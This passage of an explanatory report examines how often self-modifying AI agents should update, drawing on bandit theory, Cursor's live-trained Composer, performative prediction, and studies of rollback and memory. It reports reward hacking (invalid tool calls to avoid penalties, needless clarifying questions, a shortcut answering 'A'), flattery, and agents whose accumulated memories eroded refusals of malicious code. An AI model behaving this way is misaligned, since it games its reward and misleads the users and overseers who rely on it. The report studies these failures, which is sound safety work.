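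| Zheng and colleagues | The whole harness | 10, 20, 40, 80 tasks | 23.6%, 49.1%, 43.6%, 25.5% |

These systems differ in how much damage one update can do and how long that damage lasts. Wang, Hao and colleagues reset the weights after each task, so a bad update can harm only that task. Park and colleagues retrain from the original model every time, so the distortions of one update don't carry over into the next. Their agent solved 72.3% of the tasks with the second model's advice and no retraining, so the updates have limited influence and their schedule can make little difference.

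A poor note can mislead an agent, but the agent can still run. Even the worst schedule in Li and colleagues' experiment beat the same agent without a playbook, which scored 53.3%. In a harness, one wrong setting can stop every task until a later update repairs it. This probably explains much of the wide spread in SEAGym, though harness edits didn't produce a wide spread in the runs with GAIA2 tasks.

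How much experience an agent should gather depends on what it is about to change. It can reasonably add a note after a few tasks if the note is easy to remove later. Before it edits control code, it should gather more evidence and, above all, check that the new version runs.

### How few updates learning needs in theory

The mathematics of bandit problems gives a more general answer. A bandit problem is a repeated choice between options with unknown average payoffs, like slot machines. *Regret* is the total payoff lost by not choosing the best option from the start. Over $T$ rounds, even a learner that adjusts after every round has worst-case regret of at least about $\sqrt{T}$. In the batched version, the learner fixes its choices for a batch of rounds and sees the results only when the batch ends. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues showed in *Batched Bandit Problems* (2016) that with two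 options, about $\log\log T$ batches are enough to come close to this worst-case regret. Gao, Han and colleagues extended the result to more options in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019).

So few batches are enough because a learner can afford to test small differences for a long time. After $t$ rounds it has usually ruled out any option that is worse than the best by much more than $1/\sqrt{t}$. If the next batch ends at round $t_j$, the remaining options can cost at most about $t_j/\sqrt{t_{j-1}}$ during it. To keep this cost near $\sqrt{T}$ in every batch, the learner sets

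$$t_j = \sqrt{T\,t_{j-1}}, \qquad t_1 = \sqrt{T}$$

The batches then end after $T^{1/2}$, $T^{3/4}$, $T^{7/8}$ rounds and so on. The gap between the exponent and 1 halves with each batch, so the schedule passes $T/2$ after about $\log_2\log_2 T$ batches, and one more batch covers the remaining rounds.

The refund shop handles 73,000 conversations a year. If it had a fixed list of possible instructions and saw each result at once, its schedule would look like this, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors:

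| Batch | Ends after | On day | Differences it can detect by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 conversations | 2 | About 6 points |
| 2 | 4,400 | 23 | 1.5 points |
| 3 | 18,000 | 91 | 0.7 points |
| 4 | 36,000 | 182 | 0.5 points |
| 5 | 73,000 | 365 | 0.4 points |

So in the worst case, four changes a year would be nearly as good as one every night. The guarantee is weaker when one option is clearly better, because an agent that adjusts continuously would stop using the others much sooner. Gao and colleagues' method needs about $\log T$ batches to keep up with such an agent in those cases too, or around 16 for the shop.

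In reinforcement learning, where one action affects the situations that follow, an agent can make fewer updates by changing its policy only when it has substantially more data, for example when it has tried some action in some situation twice as often as at the last change. Bai, Xie and colleagues proved in *Provably Efficient Q-Learning with Low Switching Cost* (2019) that the number of policy changes need grow only with the logarithm of the number of episodes. Qiao, Yin and colleagues lowered this to $HSA\log\log T$ in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with loglog(T) Switching Cost* (2022), where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $S$ the number of situations, $A$ the number of actions and $T$ the total number of steps. This number hardly grows over time, but it can still be large. With 10 steps per episode, 100 situations and 5 actions, $HSA$ is already 5,000.

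### Assumptions that deployed agents break

All of these results except the general lower limit of $\sqrt{T}$ assume that the average payoff of each option never changes. The long later batches are safe only under that assumption. If a supplier changes its order format on day 92, the schedule above would leave the refund agent failing until day 182, and about half of the evidence it then used would describe the old format. Dekel, Ding and colleagues showed in *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2014) that if payoffs can change arbitrarily and each switch adds one unit of loss, the unavoidable loss grows like $T^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt{T}$. For the shop's year, that is roughly 1,700 instead of 270, again ignoring constants.

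An agent can restart its update schedule whenever conditions change. If conditions changed every month and the shop knew when, each schedule would cover 6,000 conversations and call for three or four updates, or about forty a year. The number of updates an agent needs may therefore depend much more on how often its environment changes than on how long it runs.

The theory also assumes a fixed list of options, but a self-modifying agent invents its options as it goes and may discover a second fault only after repairing the first. Four changes a year may be enough to choose among existing instructions but far too few to develop good ones. A batched learner also tries all the remaining options within each batch, while an agent that runs a single version for three months learns nothing about the alternatives.

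A bad choice in a bandit problem wastes one round and leaves the other options intact. An agent that damages its own harness can waste many rounds, as the SEAGym runs did, or lose the ability to make the next update. Bandit theory supports the claim that frequent updates are often unnecessary, but a company can't use it to choose an update interval.

### When to stop updating

An agent can also keep revising long after it has found most of the available improvements. Yin, Liu and Qi (2026), in *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?*, propose a stopping rule that reverses the idea behind ZayxShawn's commit test. The rule bets that the candidates as a group no longer bring a worthwhile average gain, which they set at one percentage point, whereas the commit test bets that one candidate is better.

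In each round, the incumbent and the candidate attempt the same validation tasks. For each task, $X$ is 1 if only the candidate succeeds, −1 if only the incumbent does, and 0 otherwise. The stake $W$ starts at 1 and changes by

$$W \leftarrow W \cdot (1 + \lambda(\varepsilon - X)), \qquad \varepsilon = 0.01$$

where the fraction $\lambda$ adapts to earlier results and never exceeds one half. At one half, a task that the candidate newly fails multiplies the stake by about 1.5, one that it newly solves cuts it to about half, and a tie raises it by 0.5%. The rule starts a fresh bet every round, so that early successes don't hide a later standstill, and stops the updates when any bet reaches 20. The round in which the winning bet began serves as an estimate of when worthwhile improvement ended, and the system returns to the version it had just before that round.

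If every candidate tied with the incumbent on 200 tasks, the stake would grow about 2.7-fold per round and reach 20 after three rounds. With 24 tasks, reaching 20 would take 25 rounds. A small test set can therefore trigger an early stop only if candidates do worse than the incumbent.

Yin and colleagues tested the rule mainly on *SkillOpt*. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it gave these results on three sets of questions:

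| Questions | Stopped after | Version returned | Tokens saved | Score on new questions, compared with the full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | 4 of 40 rounds | Round 1 | 92% | 82.4%, against 82.0% |
| GSM8K | 4 of 40 rounds | Round 1 | 90% | 97.4%, against 98.2% |
| OfficeQA | 8 of 16 rounds | Round 4 | 48% | 32.6%, against 33.7% |

None of these score differences is clearly more than chance. On GSM8K's school maths problems, however, stopping early also lowered the score by 1.6 points with Qwen3-32B and 1.2 with GPT-5.6 Luna. In a further run with DeepSeek and a smaller validation set, it raised the score by 0.4 points. Stopping early probably lowers scores slightly on GSM8K, but the saving is very large. On a set of spreadsheet tasks, where validation accuracy rose from 37.5% to 70% over 16 rounds, the rule correctly never stopped the updates.

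The stopping rule also avoided a bad late change. On LiveMath, a set of multiple-choice maths questions, the full run accepted a skill in round 16 that made the model answer "A" without reasoning. This raised the validation score because "A" was so often correct. The rule had already stopped the updates in round 8, because progress had stalled, and returned the version from round 1. But it can't detect this kind of shortcut, so if the same skill had appeared in round 2, the rule would have counted it as a large improvement.

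The guarantee against stopping too early is modest. If every round still brings a worthwhile gain on average, the rule will run for at least 20 rounds on average before a false alarm, which is half of a 40-round run. The rule also uses the average gain across all candidates, although the system keeps only the good ones. If one candidate in five gains five points and the other four each lose three, the average is a loss of 1.4 points. The rule would soon stop the updates, even though the system could still improve by using a reliable commit test to accept the good candidates.

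The rule runs outside the agent, so stopping doesn't depend on the agent's judgment. But Yin and colleagues designed it for a fixed set of tasks and assume that once updates stop being worthwhile, they won't become worthwhile again. In deployment they suddenly can, such as when a supplier changes its order format or a new tool becomes available. A deployed agent that stops updating should therefore keep measuring its results and resume when they get worse.

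## Updating from live users: what fast loops gain and what they distort

A company with very heavy traffic can collect enough experience for an update within hours. Cursor's live training of its coding model, Composer, is a well-documented case. Most of Composer's training is simulated. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the model works through coding tasks in close copies of real Cursor sessions and receives a reward for each solution. But a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, so Jackson and colleagues also train on real users' reactions. Cursor's Federico Cassano adds in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models can sometimes recognise a simulation.

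### The five-hour cycle

One cycle has five steps:

1. Cursor's software records how users respond to the current version of Composer.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. It calculates from the rewards how to adjust all of the model's weights.
4. It runs the adjusted version on its test suites to check for significant regressions.
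5. If the results are good, it releases the new version to people who use "Auto", a setting in which Cursor picks the model.

One of the test suites, CursorBench, consists of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. The typical task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks. The task descriptions are also much shorter and vaguer than in those benchmarks. This makes CursorBench a fairly realistic test, at least of the work Cursor's engineers do.

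The tests check for serious damage and don't require evidence of improvement, so slightly worse versions can pass. A five-hour cycle allows 34 versions a week. If Cursor compared each version only with the one before, and each lost a tenth of a point, Composer could lose more than three points in a week without failing a test.

### Why the data have to be fresh

Cursor first trained on live users with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of its reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion earns on average

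$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

To raise the average reward $J$, Cursor uses a standard result about its slope:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the user's code, $a$ the model's suggestion, $R$ the reward, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ the chance that a model with weights $\theta$ makes that suggestion. The average must be over suggestions from the model that Cursor is adjusting. Suppose the old version made a certain bad suggestion half the time and the new version makes it 5% of the time. The old records contain that suggestion ten times as often as the new version makes it, so a second update from them would lower its probability far too much. Reweighting the records can correct this, but it can't show how users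 would react to a suggestion that only the new version makes.

Cursor therefore has to release each version before it can learn much about what to adjust next. For Tab, releasing a version and collecting its data took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the main benefit was that unwanted suggestions interrupted them less often.

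Composer's rewards are noisy even when the data are fresh, so each update also needs a large batch. Jackson and colleagues expect stale data to make training harder and to increase the risk of pushing a behavior past the point where it helps. Cursor has enough traffic to collect batches that are both large and fresh, but the refund shop, with 200 conversations a day, would have to choose between size and freshness.

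### What the live comparison showed

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users. With live training, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses came 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues don't report sample sizes, margins of error, or how many updates the comparison covered.

Cursor reports no comparison of a five-hour update interval with a daily or weekly one. Chance is probably a smaller problem. If one conversation in ten includes a dissatisfied follow-up, Cursor can easily collect the roughly 145,000 conversations per group needed to detect a relative fall of 3.13%. The results are decent evidence that training on live users helps, but little evidence about how often to do it. Meituan's customer-service agent, *CARE*, also improved while learning from live use. Its releases were one to four weeks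 apart, and a person approved each one.

### Five hours, one hour or thirty minutes

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has compared intervals directly. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Monolith*, describe a system that recommends videos and ads and keeps learning from clicks while it runs. They tested it on a public set of seven days of ad clicks. The model trained on the first five days and then worked through the last two in order, predicting each stretch of clicks before learning from it. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that the model ranks a random ad that a user clicked above a random ad that the user ignored:

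| Update interval | AUC with updates | AUC without updates | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% | 0.24 |
| About 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% | 0.34 |
| About 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% | 0.37 |

More frequent updates gave better results each time, but updating every five hours already gave about two-thirds of the largest gain, and going from one hour to thirty minutes added very little. In a live test on one of ByteDance's ad models, continuous learning improved AUC by 14% to 18% on each of seven days. Liu and colleagues don't say how old the comparison group's model was, so this much larger gain can't be tied to a particular update interval.

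Monolith updates its parameters at two speeds. Most of them describe a single user or item, and Monolith sends the changed ones to the live system about every minute. The network that all users share changes more slowly, so ByteDance updates it once a day, when traffic is lowest. This division is sensible because a bad update to one user's parameters mainly affects that user, and new videos need fast updates because the system has no history for them.

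An update that goes live within a minute can still be based on a recommendation made a week earlier. A user may buy an item days after seeing it, so Monolith stores the details of what it showed until the purchase data arrives.

Testing on replayed clicks favors frequent updates in one respect. The users had already clicked or not, so the model couldn't affect their behavior or the data it learned from.

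### Two ways to earn reward without helping

In a live loop, each update reinforces whatever behavior earned reward, including behavior that exploits a flaw in how the company calculates the reward. Jackson and colleagues report two cases of this.

Composer calls tools to read files or run commands, and it sometimes makes an invalid call. Cursor used to discard those examples from the training data. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores −1, and Composer has a 30% chance of solving a task. A genuine attempt then scores −0.4 on average, while an attempt with an invalid call is discarded and gets no penalty. Training made genuine attempts at hard tasks less likely but didn't discourage invalid calls, so Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they noticed the problem.

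In the other exploit, Composer put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and a question left no edit to penalise. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, just as it wants Tab to stay silent when it can't tell what the programmer will do next. But while Tab's reward sets a threshold for when a suggestion is worth making, Composer's set no point beyond which it discouraged questions. The share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor's staff noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward.

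This exploit could also have inflated the results of the live comparison. Suppose 80 of 100 tasks are easy and users keep 90% of the model's edits on them, while the other 20 are risky and users keep half. Users then keep 82 of 100 edits. If the model asks a question instead of attempting ten of the risky tasks, users keep 77 of 90 edits, or 86%. The rate goes up even though the model has done less work. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether their comparison came before or after the fix.

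### Whether live users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating more likely but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation scores higher, but real users want their work done and will object, which alerts developers to the exploit. Jackson and colleagues also argue that if the reward captures what users want, a model that earns more of it is better by definition.

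In both exploits, the reward did not capture what users want. Broken calls and needless questions probably annoyed people, but Cursor discarded the broken calls, and the reward did not penalize the questions enough. Staff noticed the second exploit because they were watching a separate measure, the editing rate. Live users can therefore expose cheating only if the company records their reactions outside the reward. An exploit that pleases users is harder to catch this way, as OpenAI found when GPT-4o began to flatter them.

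Simulated training also reveals more faults than the argument suggests. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a task that required the model to rebuild a feature deleted from a program. The model found a leftover cache file and worked out the deleted function's definition from it. Cursor detected such workarounds with monitoring agents. In earlier simulated training, Cursor had noticed Composer writing long reasoning into code comments and added rewards to correct such habits. Cursor could look for these faults without exposing customers to them.

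Cursor is also reporting on its own product. Its account of the exploits is credible because it is unflattering, but it can include only the ones the company found. Without knowing how many users were affected or how long each exploit lasted, and without an outside audit, nobody can tell how well live users work as a safeguard.

### When tasks outlast the cycle

Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, which fits easily into a five-hour cycle. Jackson and colleagues expect this to change as agents work on longer tasks in the background and users check on them every few hours or less often. Feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because the user judges finished work.

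If Cursor updates its model every five hours and a result takes 20 hours to arrive, about four newer versions go live in the meantime. Cursor could keep the five-hour cycle and train on results from a version four updates old, but it would lose the fresh data that justified the short cycle, and it would have to make smaller corrections to avoid the overshooting that late results cause. It could train only on tasks that finish in time, but the model would then learn mostly from short tasks. Or it could lengthen the cycle to about a day. It may have to do that anyway, because long tasks produce fewer results than short ones in the same time, so a training batch takes longer to fill.

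Some of Cursor's feedback already arrives late. According to ZenML's *Engineering and Optimizing an Agent Harness for Production AI Coding Assistants*, the company measures how much of the agent's code users still have after fixed periods. Even a one-day wait for that figure would span almost five update cycles.

Judging finished work shows whether it succeeded, but often not why. Cursor notes that when an attempt runs to hundreds of thousands of tokens, it is hard to tell from the final reward which decision went wrong. One call to a nonexistent tool, among hundreds of valid calls, hardly affects the reward. For Composer 2.5, Cursor therefore inserted a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools. It then trained the model to act at that point, without the hint, as it would have with the hint.

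That announcement describes using 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2 and doesn't mention the live loop. Cursor trained a later model, Grok 4.5, partly on trillions of tokens of developers' interactions with agents, but in a large training run rather than through updates every few hours. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026, and the product became Grok Build on 30 November, as Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports. The company doesn't appear to have published further results from the five-hour loop.

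### Users who adapt to each version

Even with prompt feedback and a good reward, each update can change what users ask for, and so change the evidence for the next update. Programmers who find that a new version handles long jobs well will give it longer jobs. Cursor has had to revise its benchmark, CursorBench, for this reason, and tasks in the third edition involve more than twice as many files and lines of code as those in the first. A model can improve while users keep fewer of its edits, because they have started giving it harder tasks.

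Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied when repeated retraining settles down despite such reactions. In their model, a version $\theta$ is a list of numbers, and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the distribution of cases that arise when that version is in use. The *loss* $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures how badly version $\theta$ does on case $z$. Retraining picks the version with the lowest average loss on the cases that the previous version produced:

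$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A version is *stable* if retraining on its own cases returns the same version. Three numbers determine whether retraining is certain to reach one:

- The *sensitivity* $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly users respond. If the version changes by a distance of 1, the cases shift by at most $\varepsilon$ on average.
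- The *curvature* $\gamma$ is the least rate at which the slope of the loss increases as the version moves away from the best one. High curvature means that the data pin down the best version firmly.
- The *smoothness* $\beta$ is the most that the slope can change when the version or a case changes by a distance of 1.

If the version changes by some distance, the cases shift by at most $\varepsilon$ times that distance, and the slope of the loss changes by at most $\beta\varepsilon$ times it. Because the loss curves upward at a rate of at least $\gamma$, the new best version is at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ times that distance from the old one. Each retraining step is therefore at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ times as long as the last. If

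$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

the steps shrink and retraining settles at a single stable version.

Suppose an assistant's answers are $\theta$ words long and users get used to whatever length they receive, so that on average they want $200 + \varepsilon\theta$ words. The assistant measures this accurately and changes its answers to match. With half the squared error as the loss, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 1, so the process should settle if $\varepsilon$ is below 1:

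| Retraining | $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | $\varepsilon = 0.9$ | $\varepsilon = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 200 words | 200 words | 200 words |
| 1 | 300 | 380 | 420 |
| 2 | 350 | 542 | 662 |
| 5 | 394 | 937 | 1,543 |
| 10 | 400 | 1,372 | 3,706 |
| Settles at | 400 | 2,000 | Never |

Unlike the overcorrection that late results cause, this drift happens even when measurements are current and exact, because the target moves. Each update gives users what they want at the time. With a sensitivity of 0.9, the process does settle, but at ten times the original length.

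A stable version also may not have the lowest loss. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a model whose predictions of a yes-or-no outcome slightly influence that outcome. In one numerical example, a feature's true effect is 0.2 when the model has no influence. Retraining settles at an estimate of 0.22, but an estimate of 0.25 gives the lowest loss because exaggerated predictions make people behave more predictably. A company that optimised only for accuracy would therefore have a reason to influence its users.

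The condition on $\varepsilon$ is sufficient, and retraining can fail to settle when it doesn't hold. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) stresses that the guarantee disappears if any of its assumptions fails. Language models violate the curvature assumption because their loss doesn't curve upward everywhere as the weights change. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) avoids this problem by assuming that the loss curves upward in the model's predictions instead of its weights, and it measures sensitivity differently. The basic theory also assumes that users respond only to the current version. But users remember earlier versions and may take weeks to adapt, so a five-hour loop would collect reactions that partly reflect dozens of previous versions.

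### Greedy and lazy deployment

A system can learn from a new case without immediately releasing what it has learned. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways to time releases. *Greedy* deployment releases a new version after every learning step. *Lazy* deployment takes several steps on cases from the version in use before releasing the result. The developer chooses the number of steps in advance. In the lazy schedules the paper studies, this number grows with each release, so later releases come close to full retraining.

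Greedy and lazy deployment both reach the stable version if $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$. To reduce the squared distance from the stable version to a hundredth of its value, greedy deployment needs about 100 times as many cases and releases. On one of the lazy schedules, where the number of steps between releases grows with the square of the number of releases so far, the same reduction takes about 1,000 times as many cases but only 10 times as many releases. These figures come from guarantees and ignore constants, so the actual numbers can be lower.

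Greedy deployment works better when users respond weakly, because it uses each case efficiently and each release barely changes the data. As users respond more strongly, the curvature that pulls greedy deployment toward the stable version falls from $\gamma$ to $\gamma - \varepsilon\beta$. In the answer-length example, this curvature is 0.5 at a sensitivity of 0.5 and 0.1 at a sensitivity of 0.9. Lazy deployment works better as the curvature nears zero, because it learns from a fixed set of conditions between releases. It also works better when releases are expensive or users need effort to adapt to each one.

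Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found this pattern in two simulations, one of a problem like the answer-length example and one of a bank that scores loan applicants, who adjust their applications in response. In the bank simulation, the limit $\gamma/\beta$ was only about 0.01. Greedy deployment did better than lazy deployment at a sensitivity of 0.001, but lazy deployment did much better at a sensitivity of 100, about ten thousand times the limit. Full retraining still settled at that sensitivity, although it is only guaranteed to do so below the limit.

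Cursor's loop is closer to greedy deployment, although each release uses a very large batch instead of a single case. Copying the lazy schedule would be harder for Cursor than for the bank. A bank that knows whether an applicant repaid a loan can use that record to evaluate any scoring rule. Cursor knows only how a user reacted to the edit Composer made, so after a few learning steps without a release, its records no longer show how users would react to the adjusted model's edits. Cursor can still use larger batches and release less often, taking one well-measured step per release. This would give users more time to adapt between versions, but Composer would improve more slowly if users turned out to adapt little.

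## Why some changes cannot simply be rolled back

A company can tolerate more mistakes if it can undo them completely. Suppose the refund agent adds an instruction to offer refunds before customers ask, and ten days later the shop finds it is paying out too much. Restoring the old instruction file takes seconds, but by then the agent has served 2,000 customers under the new instruction and saved notes about what pleased them. It has also made ten more changes, some based on those conversations. The notes, the later changes and the refunds all remain after the rollback.

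These leftovers build up faster when the agent changes more often. Suppose one change in ten is bad, each bad change raises the rate of needless refunds by one percentage point, and the shop eventually rolls all the bad changes back. If a tenth of the effect survives each rollback and the leftovers add up, a year of nightly updates leaves the rate 3.7 percentage points higher, while a year of updates every twelve days leaves it 0.3 points higher.

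### A score for how hard each layer is to oversee

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, divides an agent into five layers. The first two are the model's pretraining and the developer's later training in how to behave, both of which are largely settled before deployment. The other three can change in use: the self-description (a standing text about what kind of assistant the agent is), the memory, and the weights. Tallam gives each layer a "governance load", a rough score for how hard it is to oversee:

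$$g = \frac{\mu\,c\,(1-r)}{o+\varepsilon}$$

Here $\mu$ is how often the layer changes, $c$ is how strongly it affects later behavior, $r$ is how reversible it is, and $o$ is how easily people can observe it. All four lie between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon = 0.05$ keeps the score finite when people can barely observe a layer.

| Layer | Rate $\mu$ | Effect $c$ | Reversibility $r$ | Visibility $o$ | Load $g$ |
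|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Later training | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Self-description | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Weights | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

Memory has a load of 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.65 / 0.60 = 0.61. The self-description changes most often but has the lowest load, because anyone can read it and restore it. Halving either the rate at which memory changes or the part of each change that can't be undone would halve memory's load.

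Tallam chose these values for illustration, and the ranking depends on them. The weights score highest partly because their reversibility is only 0.10. That value is reasonable for removing one lesson from a trained network, since the lesson is spread across many numbers. But a company that keeps a copy of the old weights can restore all of them exactly. With a reversibility of 0.90, the load of the weights falls from 0.90 to 0.10, well below that of memory. The formula shows how the four properties trade off, but a company can't use it to decide how often to update.

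### Restoring the description but not the memory

Tallam also tested restoring only the most visible layer, the agent's self-description. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, and its original self-description contained instructions to be careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with a description containing instructions to be concise and decisive. The agent then had repeated conversations in which a user asked for speed and few caveats, and it decided what to remember. Finally, Tallam restored the original description but kept the memories.

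In each condition the agent advised on five workplace problems, such as a suspicious payment and a rushed software fix. A second model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers from 1 to 7:

| Condition | Decisive style | Thoroughness | Awareness of uncertainty | Match with current description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memories | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memories | 7.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
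| Edited description, with memories | 7.0 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memories kept | 5.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

The edit raised the score for decisive style by 5 points, and 3.4 of those points (68%) remained after the restoration, as did 94% of the loss in thoroughness.

The experiment is very small, with one model, five tasks and a judge from the same model family, and Tallam reports no repeated runs or margins of error. The user had asked for fast answers with few caveats, so memories of those conversations might have made the agent more decisive even if its description had never changed. Tallam didn't test an agent that stored memories under the original description, so the experiment can't show how much of the 68% came from the edit. The agent may also have been doing its job by remembering what its user asked for. No test restored the memory along with the description,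 so the experiment doesn't show whether a complete rollback would have worked.

An agent may not behave as its instruction file describes even after the file is restored, so a reviewer who checked only the file would approve a rollback that hadn't worked.

### Which layer should set the pace of review

Tallam concludes that people should review an agent at the pace of its deepest changing layer, because reviews of the most visible layer miss what has already spread below it. This is good advice when the deeper layer changes faster than the visible one. If the refund shop reviews its agent's instructions every three months while the agent writes notes in 200 conversations a day, the notes will determine much of its behavior before the next review.

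The rule works badly when the deeper layer changes more slowly, as the weights do in Tallam's table. If an agent rewrites its instructions every night and the company retrains its weights once a month on the resulting conversations, a monthly review would satisfy the rule because the weights are the deepest changing layer. But a bad instruction written on 2 June could then shape four weeks of conversations and, through retraining, affect the weights.

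Tallam's argument about spreading effects supports checking each change before a deeper layer absorbs its effects. With monthly retraining, the company has until the next training run to catch a bad instruction and exclude the conversations it affected. When the agent writes notes, the effects start spreading with the first customer, so a check after the change goes live is already late. The shop could instead label each note with the version of the instructions the agent was using. That wouldn't stop the spread, but it would make the affected notes easy to find.

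### Safety lost as memory accumulates

The notes an agent saves can do harm even when each one looks harmless. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied a coding agent that ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B and improved by saving notes on strategies from past work. Before three rounds of fixing ordinary software bugs, the agent refused 99.4% of requests to write malicious code. Afterwards, when it could see its notes, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced working malicious code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

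The model's weights had not changed, so deleting the strategies should bring the refusals back, but the agent would also lose what it had learned about fixing bugs. Shao and colleagues tried to restore the refusals without losing that knowledge by telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself. The refusal rate rose only to 66.9%, recovering a little over a quarter of what had been lost.

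In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, Shao and colleagues tested an agent on ten further requests after every tenth conversation. It behaved stably until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, which taught it to link refunds with good ratings. This is a single run with ten test requests, so the timing means little, but it shows how one rewarded mistake can become a policy. When models trained themselves by changing their weights, safety declined gradually over 200 steps. Extra safety training afterwards raised one such model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before self-training.

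None of these experiments varied the update frequency. Shao and colleagues compared agents before and after self-modification or followed them over time, so their results can't show whether an agent that learned from the same experience in fewer updates would have stayed safer. The sudden collapse suggests that a good result at one check is little evidence of how the agent will behave in the next ten conversations.

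*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later supported the main finding. The researchers gave seven models memories from harmless tasks only, and all seven became more likely to carry out harmful requests. On one set of harmful web-browsing tasks, GPT-4o complied with 37% without memories and 51% with them. When the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, it complied with 38%, so the increase came from the content of the memories, not the longer prompt. Most of the memories described how to get things done, and few described when to stop. No model returned to its original level of safety as it gained more experience.

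Zhao, Zhang and colleagues varied how many memories the agent consulted at once, but not how often it updated. The agent was less safe when it consulted more memories. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks.

Other studies support the same conclusion. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), unsafe behavior fell substantially when the researchers removed the evolved memory. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes agents that succeed at a task in an unsafe way and save the method as a reusable skill. *SEABench* (2026) found that self-modifying agents failed safety tests markedly more often than matched agents that did not modify themselves. It attributes the failures to self-modification as a whole and does not determine how changes to different parts interact, the question that matters most for a partial rollback.

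### Deleting a memory and what came from it

Wiping the whole memory also deletes useful entries, so a company would usually prefer to delete only the bad ones. But agents copy from their own notes. If the refund agent writes "customers like it when I offer a refund first", it may later copy this into a monthly summary and then into a skill for handling complaints. Deleting the original note leaves the summary and the skill in use.

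In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) deleted, corrected or invalidated entries in six existing memory systems and counted the affected items, including everything derived from those entries. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items remained available to the agent. Their method uses records of which item came from which to withdraw everything derived from the changed entries, then tries to rebuild what it can from information that is still valid. With complete records, the share of affected items still available falls to zero by design.

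Rebuilding was much harder. After deletions, the method restored 22.4% of the items it classified as potentially repairable in one set of tests and only 5.1% in another, mainly because it could not recompute many items without the deleted entry. It restored more after corrections, 45.1% and 33.1%, because a correction supplies a replacement entry.

A conclusion can be worth keeping even if a faulty memory contributed to it. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair method that keeps a conclusion if it also rests on at least one source the fault did not affect, and reruns only the steps that the corrected answer needs. In 150 test cases, this method produced a correct answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% for the best alternative, in which a language model judged what to repair. The narrower repair saved work and kept all the good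 memories, but it left more of the fault behind. When the agent used the repaired memory again, the failure recurred at a rate of 26.6%, compared with 12.1% for the alternative.

Deleting memories can itself be hard to reverse. In *CrystalMem*, Wu and Huang (2026) cut agents' memory space to a quarter of its size and later restored the full space. Under four ordinary ways of managing memory, the agents recovered only 71% to 89% of their earlier performance, because the entries they had discarded or condensed were gone. A system that kept enough of each entry to rebuild it recovered 98%. A company that removes suspect memories should therefore keep them where the agent can't read them.

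### Edits that fail a recovery check

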